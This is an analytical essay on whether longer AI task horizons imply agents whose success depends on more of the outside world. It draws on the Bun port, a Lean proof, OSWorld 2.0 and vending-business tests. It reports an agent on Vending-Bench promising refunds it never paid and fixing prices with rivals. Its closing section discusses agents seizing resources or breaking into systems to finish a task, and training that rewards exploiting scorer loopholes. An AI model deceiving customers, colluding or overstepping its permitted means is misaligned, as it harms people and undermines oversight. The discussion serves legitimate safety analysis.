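An event can change whether a goal succeeds only if it happens before the verdict, and a longer wait leaves room for more events. Suppose that events capable of changing the verdict arrive at random, at an average rate of r per day. The chance that at least one arrives within d days is

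P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−r × d)

If such an event comes once every 100 days on average, the chance of at least one is about 1% during a one-day wait, 26% during 30 days and 97% during a year. Longer waits also widen the footprint because slower processes have time to affect the outcome. For example, a rival can develop and launch a competing product in a year but not in an afternoon.

This is a good argument, and it probably explains why the second premise seems obvious. But it holds only if the verdict depends on something that events can change, a condition that is easy to miss. A working proof checker will give the same verdict on the same file next year as today, so r is close to zero and waiting adds almost nothing.

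The argument also concerns d, which the time horizon does not measure. In METR's suite, a program scores the work at the end of the run, whether the task would take a person one minute or 30 hours. The wait from an agent's first action to the verdict is then roughly its running time, and running time depends on speed as well as on the amount of work:

running time = human task time / speed relative to a person

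A person who spends 160 hours on a task, at 40 hours a week, finishes in four weeks, or 672 elapsed hours. An agent that works 20 times as fast without breaks finishes in eight hours, and one that works five times as fast still finishes in 32. If disturbances occur on average once every 100 days, the chance of at least one during the task is 24% for the person and about 0.3% for the faster agent.

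An agent's exposure to outside events can therefore fall even as the measured length of its tasks rises. For example, if one agent does 40-hour tasks at five times human speed and its successor does 160-hour tasks at 40 times human speed, task length quadruples but running time halves, from eight hours to four. These speeds are invented, and real running times will fall only if agents speed up faster than their tasks lengthen.

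### Three tests

In a closed task, the agent works in a bounded workspace, such as its own copy of some code, and a person or program can tell whether it succeeded by examining the work as soon as it is finished. In a task judged by its outcome, success depends on what later happens outside the workspace, such as whether customers buy, other people adopt the product, or voters turn out.

When the tests give different results, what the verdict depends on matters most. An examiner who marks a mathematics paper after the summer holidays still marks only what is on the paper, so the delay doesn't make the exam outcome-judged. A copywriter's work is outcome-judged if the fee depends on sales, even if the copywriter writes the advertisement alone in a locked room.

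Combining this distinction with human task time gives four cells:

| | Closed | Outcome-judged |
|---|---|---|
| Short (minutes) | Fix a bug in a program's input files so that the program runs | Write the subject line of a charity's email to bring in more donations |
| Long (months) | Translate a large program into another language so that it passes the same tests | Run a campaign to win an election |

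METR's tasks are all closed (the left-hand column), so the growth in time horizons means that agents can complete longer closed tasks. To infer wider causal footprints, we would also need a shift to tasks judged by their outcome (the right-hand column). That shift would follow automatically if every task that took months had to be judged by its outcome, but two large pieces of work from 2026 belong in the bottom left cell, which holds long closed tasks.

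### The Bun port

Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner began it in 2021 in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory largely by hand. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that memory errors kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust is a language whose compiler rejects many such errors before the code can run.

Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it, with bug fixes, security fixes and new features on hold. He did it in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He is not neutral, since Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and now employs him. But his account of the work is unusually detailed and includes what went wrong.

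Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner started the agents on all 1,448. About two minutes later they were undoing one another's work, because they shared a repository and some ran commands that set aside or erased unsaved changes. He had Claude ban those commands, then split the work among four copies of the repository with 16 agents on each.

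Sumner's log shows about 800,000 new lines on the first day. None of the translated code worked at first, and most of the remaining time went on fixing compiler errors, then getting individual commands to run, and finally passing the tests. At least two agents reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the changes and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. One caught a passage that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner watched over the agents for most of the 11 days, and when he found a recurring fault, he changed their instructions rather than fixing the code by hand.

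The port was a closed task by all three tests. The agents worked on copies of the repository. The main measure of success was Bun's existing test suite, which checks a million assertions about how the program behaves, and the results were available as soon as the tests finished. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could run against both the Rust and Zig versions. Sumner's opinion is also part of the footprint because he had to decide whether to adopt the result, but he formed that opinion by comparing the new code with the old and watching the tests pass.

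In July, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and inferred that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices. Nothing that happened on those devices could affect whether the agents had passed the tests in May, so the agents' goal was closed. But Sumner wanted the port to give users fewer crashes, a goal judged by its outcome, and only months of use can show whether he succeeded.

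The port also shows how speed reduces exposure. It took eleven days, whereas Sumner ruled out a human rewrite because he could not leave users without improvements for a year. During that year, users would have kept running into the old bugs and might have switched to other tools.

The port shows that a very large amount of work can have a narrow footprint, but it is weaker evidence of how much of that work one agent could do unaided. It does not imply a time horizon of a year, because Sumner designed the process and kept correcting it. Much of the work also consisted of translating files in parallel, whereas a time horizon counts only serial labour.

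### A proof that computers checked in a day

Some mathematicians write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The Lean community maintains Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean that he said proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

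ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Alpöge had worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One technique in that proof doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he found a substitute for it and credits Claude with the crucial steps after that. He admits he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

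The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. They checked four things:

1. The formal statement is the right one. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the claim in the file, but it can't tell whether that claim is the famous problem. Mathlib contains a formal version of the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
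2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. The code proves that statement. Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including Lean's own kernel and programs that other people had written in different languages. Two of the checkers also have a proof of their own, based on set theory, that they will reject any invalid argument.

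Mathematicians could even close the workspace completely. ENTER.CO describes checks collected by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, including a rebuild of the project on a machine without a network. The rebuild exactly reproduced the exported proof, a file of more than 61 billion bytes. So nearly everything that mattered for getting Lean to accept a proof of Mathlib's statement was on one computer.

The same proof would have a much wider footprint if the agent's goal were to win the million dollars that the Clay Mathematics Institute offers for settling the hypothesis. The institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. By early December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could have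 the prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era." The agent would depend on editors, other mathematicians and the institute's interpretation of its rules, each of which could change the result over a period of years.

The proof also shows that output size can be a poor measure of task length. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, which Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says proves the same results. The original was more than 200 times as long, largely because it contained so much material that the argument did not need. Both versions meet the same goal and have the same footprint.

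The proof has no human task time, because no person had completed the task. Fermat's Last Theorem gives a better comparison. A written proof already existed, and in 2024 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began translating it into Lean on a multi-year grant, taking for granted the mathematics known by about the 1980s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude completed the whole project in 11 days and about 14 million lines. Here too, a proof checker judged the final result of work that people had expected to take years.

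### Cases in between

Many tasks pass one or two of the tests for being closed. Suppose an agent writes a long market analysis and a specialist marks it against a list of requirements. The agent works in its own files, and the mark depends on the finished report and might arrive the next day. The task is nearly closed, except that a person decides the mark. The specialist's knowledge, patience and taste are therefore part of the footprint, and the agent could get a higher mark by making a weak argument sound authoritative. If the specialist instead waits a year and marks the same report on whether its forecasts came true, the task becomes outcome-judged.

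Getting maintainers to accept a code change is a more open task. Other people keep altering the project while the change waits for review, and one of them may solve the same problem first. The maintainers' decision depends on the code, but also on their plans for the project and whether they want to maintain the feature for years. They may take weeks to reply and then ask for revisions, which gives the agent a reason to persuade them as well as improve the code. However, the footprint stops growing once they accept the change, and the agent has succeeded even if users later dislike the feature.

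Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending business, is harder to classify. Within the simulation, the task is judged by its outcome, because success depends on how much money the business makes, and customers and suppliers affect the result. But those customers and suppliers are parts of a program, and months of simulated trading take only as long as the computer and the agent need to process them. Viewed from outside the simulation, the whole task is closed, and its real footprint contains the program, its random numbers and the machine it runs on.

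Wang, Wen and colleagues note that runs on Vending-Bench can exceed 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, even though each decision is simple. Such a test can therefore require an agent to cope with delayed consequences without giving it any reason to influence real people. It does not establish whether this ability would work in a real shop or whether the agent would pursue the same goal there.

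### Other people in long projects

Kwa of METR notes that most months-long projects are collaborative, so the Bun port and the Riemann proof may be exceptions. Somebody with a three-month project usually needs answers from colleagues and approval from a manager, and often has to change direction when a client does. On this view, long closed tasks are possible but rare, and an agent that takes on longer work will in practice have to depend on more people.

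This seems right as a description of present jobs, but people have organised those jobs around the limits of human workers. Employers divide a large project among a team partly because one person would take too long or wouldn't know enough, and the team members then depend on one another. Adding agents can replace some of this collaboration between people. In the Bun port, one set of agents wrote the code and another reviewed it, all of them inside the copied repositories. The port still had authors and reviewers, but the work couldn't be held up by a colleague going on holiday or changing jobs.

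This reply covers the people who share the labour, but not the people whose response is the purpose of the work, such as voters in an election or customers in a shop. A thousand agents could write campaign speeches in an afternoon, but the candidate would still have to wait until polling day for people to vote.

It is also weaker for projects that start with finding out what other people want. Sumner had a working program to copy and a million assertions about how it should behave, and Alpöge had a formal statement that experts had already vetted. A team building a new records system for a hospital has neither, so it has to ask nurses and doctors what they need, show them drafts and find out which of their first answers were wrong. Once the team has turned those answers into tests, agents could do much of the programming as closed work, and the company might divide the project that way to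 save money. The nurses would still be in the project's footprint, though not in that of an agent whose only goal was to pass the tests.

Two well-known cases from programming and mathematics can't show how often long work can have such a complete criterion in advance, because programs that can check the work are unusually common in both fields. The objection therefore gives a reason to expect long tasks and wide footprints to go together in many jobs, particularly those that involve serving or persuading people.

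## Whether gains on closed tasks carry over to open-ended work

An agent that runs a campaign or a shop has to deal with people who change their minds, and METR's tasks include no such people. Growth in the length of closed tasks that agents can complete therefore leads to wider causal footprints only if the skills behind it carry over to open-ended work, which is the argument's third premise. The skills need not carry over in full, since an agent could be far worse at open-ended work than at closed tasks of the same length and still improve equally fast at both.

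Suppose the best agents' horizon on closed tasks is k times their horizon on open-ended work, and both horizons double every d days. Open-ended work then lags behind by

lag = d × log₂ k

If k is 33 and d is 131 days (METR's estimate for models since 2023), the lag is 131 × 5.04 days, or about 22 months. A lag that long would matter a great deal to someone buying an agent this year, but it would hardly affect an argument about where agents are heading.

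A difference in growth rates compounds. If closed horizons double every four months and open-ended ones every eight, the ratio between them grows 64-fold over four years. The open-ended horizon would still have grown 64-fold, so a moderately slower rate would delay wider causal footprints, and only a rate that falls towards zero would rule them out. A long delay would, however, give people time to change how they train and use agents. Evidence about growth rates is therefore the most useful, but most of the available evidence is about levels.

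### Sixteen kinds of mess

METR looked for a difference in rates from the start. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, an early version of the time-horizon paper, left aside the 66 shortest tasks and gave each of the others a messiness score. This counts how many of 16 features of untidy real work a task has. Some of the features make success depend on more of the world, while others make a task harder without involving anything outside the workspace:

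| Effect on the footprint | Features in METR's list |
|---|---|
| Widen it | The surroundings change while the agent works; the agent must coordinate with others in real time; others exploit poor choices; some mistakes are irreversible; the task is hard to restart; scoring is not purely automatic |
| Depends on the task | A resource is limited; the agent must seek out information; the task comes from real life |
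| Only add difficulty | The situation is new; the instructions don't fully explain the scoring; the task supplies no way to check the work; the solution must handle cases nobody mentioned; the effects of a different choice are hard to work out; the agent must modify itself; the agent must improve its own abilities |

Irreversible mistakes belong in the first row because outside disruptions matter more when an agent can't undo their effects. A power cut halfway through a task usually makes no difference to the verdict if the agent can go back to a saved copy, but it matters much more if the agent can't. The second row is less clear because an agent might seek information in a manual on its own disk or from a customer who takes a week to reply, and only the customer widens the footprint much.

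The mean score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Since every feature counts equally, a task can reach the average score through the features in the third row alone. A search for a proof in a new area of mathematics could reach that score while depending on almost nothing outside one computer.

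Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But when Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a tidier group, success improved at a similar rate in both, with no sign of a plateau in the messier group. This is some of the best early evidence that gains carry over, because it compares growth rates for the same models. The evidence is limited because even the messier group contained only slightly untidy tasks. Kwa and colleagues designed these checks to detect large differences, and they accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the work software engineers do in their jobs.

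They also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software projects, and found an even shorter doubling time. They suspect the human times for the easier bugs are too low, because they were estimated for maintainers who know the code. Measured growth can therefore differ even between two sets of closed programming tasks because of how people estimate task lengths.

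In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are too unrealistic for us to learn much from the chart. He quotes METR's own list of differences from real work. A program scores every task, which restricts the form of the solution and reduces the need for value judgments. None of the tasks involves coordinating or competing with other autonomous agents, few require using a scarce resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace a large share of knowledge workers.

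He is right about the tasks, and other agents and mistakes with serious consequences are among the features that matter most for footprints. But "almost nothing" seems too strong. Growth has been similar on messier tasks, which is some evidence that the gains carry over. To undermine the long-run inference, he would need a reason to think that agents improve more slowly at dealing with other agents or avoiding serious mistakes, not just that they are worse at these things now. His other main complaint, that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, also affects the level of the task-length estimates more than their growth rate, as ErnestScribbler's re-analysis suggests.

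METR had noticed the difference in levels itself. Its announcement post for the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. Most of an assistant's tasks are short. Booking a meeting takes a few minutes, but it depends on several people's diaries and on knowing who will mind rescheduling. Agents in 2025 were therefore failing at work that was open-ended but not long.

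### A desktop that changes during the task

XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests agents on 108 computer tasks that have many of the messy features METR's tasks lacked. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. To submit an expenses claim in one task, the agent has to learn an old reimbursement site from a tutorial, pick the right amount out of confusing receipts, and trace the order through email and bank records. A new email changes the claim while the agent is working. The agent also has to notice an inconsistency that only the user can explain, and ask about it.

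The benchmark awards points for an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Programs check most of them by examining the final state of the files and websites. Language models judge the rest, which account for about 12% of the total score. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the points. If every completed task earned full marks, the unfinished ones averaged about 43%, so the agent typically did a substantial part of a task before failing.

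Agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked the user, and handed in work they hadn't checked. They rarely failed because they couldn't click a button or write code. Less than 7% of their effort went into finding and fixing their own errors. An agent would need to avoid these mistakes to run a real business, so they are some evidence that skill at closed programming tasks isn't enough.

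The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the original benchmark, whose median task takes about two minutes. It is tempting to attribute the whole drop to messiness. But the new tasks are also about 48 times longer, which is 5.6 doublings. In METR's curve, going from 83.5% to 20.6% over that distance requires a slope of

β = (1.62 + 1.35) / 5.6 ≈ 0.53

where 1.62 and −1.35 are the values of x at which σ(x) equals the two success rates. That is close to the slopes implied by METR's own data. Greater length could therefore explain the drop without any separate effect of messiness, although it doesn't follow that it does.

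By the same rough fit, the model's 50% horizon for this kind of work is about 17 minutes. METR's estimate for the earlier Opus 4.6 on software tasks is about 12 hours, roughly 40 times longer. Two medians are weak evidence, but the ratio is consistent with METR's 40- to 100-fold gap for visual computer use. Part of that gap comes from weak image processing rather than from how much of the world a task depends on.

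*OSWORLD 2.0* also suggests that the time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for agents. Completion falls towards zero on the longest workflows, but agents also often struggle with tasks that people find easy. For example, if a page reloads just before a click, a person will see it and wait, while an agent working from a screenshot taken a second earlier may click on the wrong thing.

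These results don't measure growth, because they compare models from one period, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones. The benchmark tests whether an agent can keep up with a changing situation, but its tasks are still closed. The 31 websites are private copies, a program sends the new emails, the user is a simulation with a fixed set of facts, and no real person's decision affects the score.

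### Work that nobody can check quickly

Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Skills learned on closed tasks could therefore fail to carry over to tasks that developers can't easily score, whatever their length.

In its November 2026 capability update, METR tested whether gains on closed tasks carry over to open-ended work by giving models tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Newsroom America also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

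These findings on evaluation design seem to conflict, but they could both be true if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being useful enough for its researchers to adopt, or if the bar refers to a combined rating of several designs. On either reading, performance has improved but remains low, and a change from one verbal grade to another can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

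Designing an evaluation for an expert to mark is nearly a closed task, like the market analysis that a specialist marks against a list. The result is therefore evidence of judgment, which wide-footprint work often needs, but not of the ability to do wide-footprint work itself. A direct test of such work would be whether other laboratories adopted the evaluation and learned from it over the following year.

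How easily a program can check the work doesn't fully explain where agents do well. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that they are best at software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used METR's transcripts of agents at work to test several hypotheses about where they excel and found little or no support for any of them. It attributes this mostly to limits in the data and the method, but also treats the result as moderate evidence that simple, measurable properties of tasks don't explain where agents excel.

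Developers' choice of training tasks may matter as much. Epoch AI found no recent acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems that models work on without external tools. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not recently focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of setup. If that explains the result, agents might improve quickly at some neglected kinds of work once developers build training tasks for them. Building such tasks would be harder for the kind of work Understanding AI describes, where it is sometimes unclear what needs doing.

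### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's figures from November 2026 come from tasks that its research staff actually gave to agents, which makes them more realistic than any of the benchmarks above. Success means that the agent finished without human intervention. Success rates at least doubled between March and October, both on tasks of two to four hours and on tasks of four to eight, but they varied widely by the kind of work:

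| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The first, third and last rates come from OpenAI's account of what it calls the jagged frontier, and the other two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same data. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

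Agents completed only a quarter of the code for serving models unaided, although benchmarks suggest they should be good at this sort of work. They succeeded four times out of five at monitoring training runs, which depends on a changing process involving many machines. The results are nearly the opposite of what we would expect if wide footprints were what made agents fail, since communication should then have gone badly and programming well. The comparison is imperfect, because monitoring and communication tasks may be shorter, and an agent that only watches a process can hardly damage it. But it does suggest that something other than the footprint explains most of the variation in success.

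One likely candidate is that people expect more from code than passing tests. TechRadar reports that agents still have trouble with software quality, planning experiments and producing reliable results, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix. Other programmers must be able to maintain the code, and it must work with systems not mentioned in the instructions. These standards are harder to write down than a test suite, but many still concern the code and the computers around it.

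OpenAI's staff also thought people were still better at choosing ideas. Researchers in post-training (the later stages of a model's training) and in safety said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who worked on the first stage of training said they had developed solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had made important suggestions. One researcher said he was better than the agents at seeing which ideas deserved attention but was not at all confident that this would last. These are opinions from people whose jobs are at stake, so I would not give them much weight as forecasts.

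The figures do allow a rough estimate of growth on real work. If the tasks in each band are treated as if they all had its middle length on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 for the longer, METR's curve passes through both success rates and gives a horizon for each month:

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
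| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time is much shorter on OpenAI's real tasks than on METR's benchmark, but it grows at nearly the same rate. The length at which they succeed 80% of the time has hardly grown on the real tasks. Success rose proportionally more on longer tasks, so the curve of success rate against task length became flatter, which pushes the 80% point back towards shorter tasks.

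The 80% horizons are much less reliable than the 50% horizons because they fall far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have risen only from 2.2 hours to about 2.3. Testing shorter tasks would give a better estimate of the 80% horizon than fitting any curve to the existing data.

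Changes in what people delegate could bias either row. Staff who come to trust the agents may delegate harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Staff may also learn which requests fail and stop making them, which would exaggerate it. OpenAI warns that its figures reflect these choices as well as the quality of its models.

### Naam's factor of 33

Naam argues from the same data that the benchmark charts misrepresent both the level and the growth of real ability. At 80% success, he finds a 33-fold gap between benchmark-derived and observed horizons at OpenAI and a 41-fold gap at Google. Against the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

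The factors of 33 and 41 compare each company's results with the benchmark estimate for the same models. Naam also compares the companies' results with his estimate for the best model available on September 1, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. However, 26.7 hours is an extrapolation well beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

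Naam lists three objections to his own argument, including that the Epoch Capabilities Index, which he converts into time horizons, may not be the ideal measure. The index combines many benchmarks, and an error in the conversion would change every ratio. Only a very large error could remove the gap, though, because OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original suite.

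Another possible explanation for the 33-fold gap is that Anthropic is far ahead of the companies in his data. Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures, but METR spent 11 weeks examining its internal data. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's finding that by October the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This finding was based partly on test scores from three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. It applies to tasks that are easy to measure, so it doesn't show whether real work improved equally fast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing. Anthropic's lead alone could explain the gap only if the company were about 22 months ahead at METR's doubling rate since 2023, which is hard to believe.

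The third objection is that some real tasks may be impossible. METR made sure that at least one person had completed each task in its original suite, whereas an employee can ask for something that can't be done. If a fifth of requests were impossible, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time at any task length. Removing that fifth from OpenAI's October figures raises the success rates to 57.5% and 43.75%. In the rough fit above, the 80% horizon then rises from 16 minutes to 44, which narrows the gap considerably but still leaves it more than tenfold.

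The choice of people used to set the human baseline could matter more. METR bases its horizons on the times of outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff to fix its code. If OpenAI's task lengths describe how long its own researchers would need, which seems likely but isn't certain, a two-hour OpenAI task might take an outsider 10 to 36 hours. Adjusting for this would shrink the gap from a factor of 33 to between about 2 and 7. An agent that lacks an employee's knowledge of the code would still be less useful to the employer, but the gap would then come largely from missing knowledge, which a company could supply by giving the agent better records.

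Naam's claim about growth would be more damaging if true. He finds that from June to October OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than either the scenario or the benchmark trend predicted, and that the gap is widening. The rough fit to the March and October figures supports his claim at the 80% success rate but contradicts it at 50%. Because the result depends so much on the chosen success rate, and covers only a few months and a changing mix of tasks, it doesn't show that progress on real work is slower in general. It does give good reason to doubt that reliability on real work is keeping pace with the headline horizon.

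### Shops and freelance projects

OpenAI's tasks are real, but an employee can usually judge the results soon after the agent finishes. Tests that score an agent by the money it earns come closer to work judged by its outcome, and the best-known of these have the agent run vending machines.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives agents a simulated vending business with $500 and a fee of $2 a day. An agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the takings, and its score is what the business is worth at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, averaged about $2,200, while a person who tried the same task finished with $844. But the agents were erratic, and even Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a run that ended with less than the starting $500. Some agents assumed a delivery had arrived when it hadn't and never recovered from the mistake. In one run, an agent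 that believed its business had closed tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later released a harder version that simulates a year of trading, with suppliers who may try to overcharge the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with an average of about $5,000 and Opus 4.6, in February 2026, with about $8,000. Opus 4.6 had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, and it made some of the money by promising refunds it didn't pay. When several agents ran competing machines, it also coordinated prices with its rivals. It therefore raised its score partly by influencing simulated people in ways a real business could not defend. The dollar totals can't be converted into task lengths, so they can't be compared with METR's growth rate.

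Running a real shop went less well. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Staff talked the agent into discounts, and it sold them metal cubes at a loss. Its profits therefore depended on how well it resisted customers' requests. Vending-Bench left out this part of the footprint because its simulated customers responded to prices according to a formula and couldn't ask for discounts.

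In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop used newer Claude models and expanded to other offices. It largely stopped making weekly losses. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to better tools and to procedures that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Staff could still mislead the agent, which was ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of a large quantity of onions until somebody pointed out that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures.

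The two phases give some support to the third premise, since a later system did better at a real task judged by its outcome. But the model, the tools and the procedures all changed together, so the comparison doesn't show that the skills that raise scores on closed tasks caused the improvement. The customers were also mostly employees of the company that made the model, and many of them enjoyed trying to trick it.

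Agents can have low success rates on freelance work even without demanding customers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, product animations and small games. The projects took people about 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compared each agent's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept them. The best agent at the time, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

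That figure is more than a year old and comes from models that companies have since replaced several times, so it is a poor guide to present ability. It also measures ability at one point in time, not growth, and mostly on closed work. The evaluators judged finished files, with no real client to change the brief and no sales to wait for. Agents often failed because files were incomplete or damaged, or because the work looked amateurish, and an agent could avoid these problems without a wide causal footprint.

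Evidence about gains on work judged by its outcomes will remain scarce, partly because the outcomes take so long. An agent can attempt METR's whole suite within days, but a one-year trial in a real shop takes a year. If horizons on closed tasks kept doubling at the rate METR has measured since 2023, they would grow about sevenfold in that time, and the shop's owner would probably have replaced the agent.

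## How a closed task can still draw in the outside world

A task is closed because of how someone judges the result, but an agent can still act on the outside world to produce that result. For example, a program can check a proof on one computer, but an agent searching for that proof might rent more computers, write to mathematicians or break into another laboratory's files. This possibility is the most serious objection to assuming that closed tasks have narrow causal footprints.

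The definition of a causal footprint allows a closed task to depend on the outside world, because it lets the agent respond to changes. If an agent working on a proof has no network connection, idle machines in an Ohio data centre make no difference to whether it succeeds. If the agent can spend money, the price of renting those machines may matter. If it is able and willing to break in, the data centre's security may matter as well. The written goal is the same in all three cases, but the footprint grows with the means the agent would use.

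### A machine asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis

Long before Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, writers on AI risk used the problem to illustrate how a closed task could draw in outside resources. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a program set to solve it might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the example in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 12*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, lists it under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal at people's expense. In Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a machine told to solve an unnamed mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked the question.

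Resources help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals would have reason to acquire them. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that this can apply even to a goal that looks easy to finish, such as making 32 paperclips. Once the agent has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Every check raises the probability of success a little, so the agent never reaches a point where stopping is better. An agent with a finished proof could likewise keep running it through new checkers on new machines, in case the earlier ones had a fault.

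The argument requires an agent that prefers any increase in its chance of success, gives up nothing it values to get that increase, and is powerful enough to take the resources. Bostrom acknowledges these conditions. His paperclip agent keeps testing only if testing has no relevant downside, and he accepts that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents that have no easy way to do so or that face equally powerful competitors.

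Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis without destroying the solar system. This is weak evidence against the thought experiment, which concerns an agent that works without a mathematician and doesn't have enough permitted resources for the task.

### Budgets, stopping rules and ordinary training

Real agents do have costs, and even a small cost changes the result. An agent that weighs cost against success should take a further step only if

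V × (p₂ − p₁) > c

where V is the value of success, p₁ and p₂ are the chances of success before and after the step, and c is what the step costs. Say that a correct proof is worth $10,000, the agent has a 1% doubt about the one it has found, and each new check costs $2 and halves the doubt. The first check is worth $50, the second $25, and the sixth only about $1.56, so the agent stops after five. If c is zero, it never stops.

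A stopping rule is simpler still. An agent that only needs to be 99% sure would hand in this proof without further checks. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 12*, readers propose accepting a fixed level of certainty and capping the energy an agent may use. *Superintelligence 12* suggests that short time horizons and goals that need few resources make building infrastructure less worthwhile.

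These replies work well when the agent has succeeded and is only making sure, but less well when it is failing. If the permitted means give no chance of success and somebody else's server gives a 5% chance, using the server is worth $500 to the agent in the example. A rule to stop at 99% certainty never takes effect, because the agent never gets close to that level. The cost term, c, may not help either, since the server's owner pays for the electricity and the damage. It deters the agent only if it includes what the agent takes from other people, or a penalty for taking it.

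Ordinary training should also help, because an agent that spent its episode trying to seize a data centre would usually score worse than one that worked on its task. Reinforcement learning should therefore make such attempts rarer. However, this depends on the training tasks. If some of their scorers have loopholes, training rewards agents for finding them. Rewarding persistence on hard problems could also make agents more persistent in getting past restrictions.

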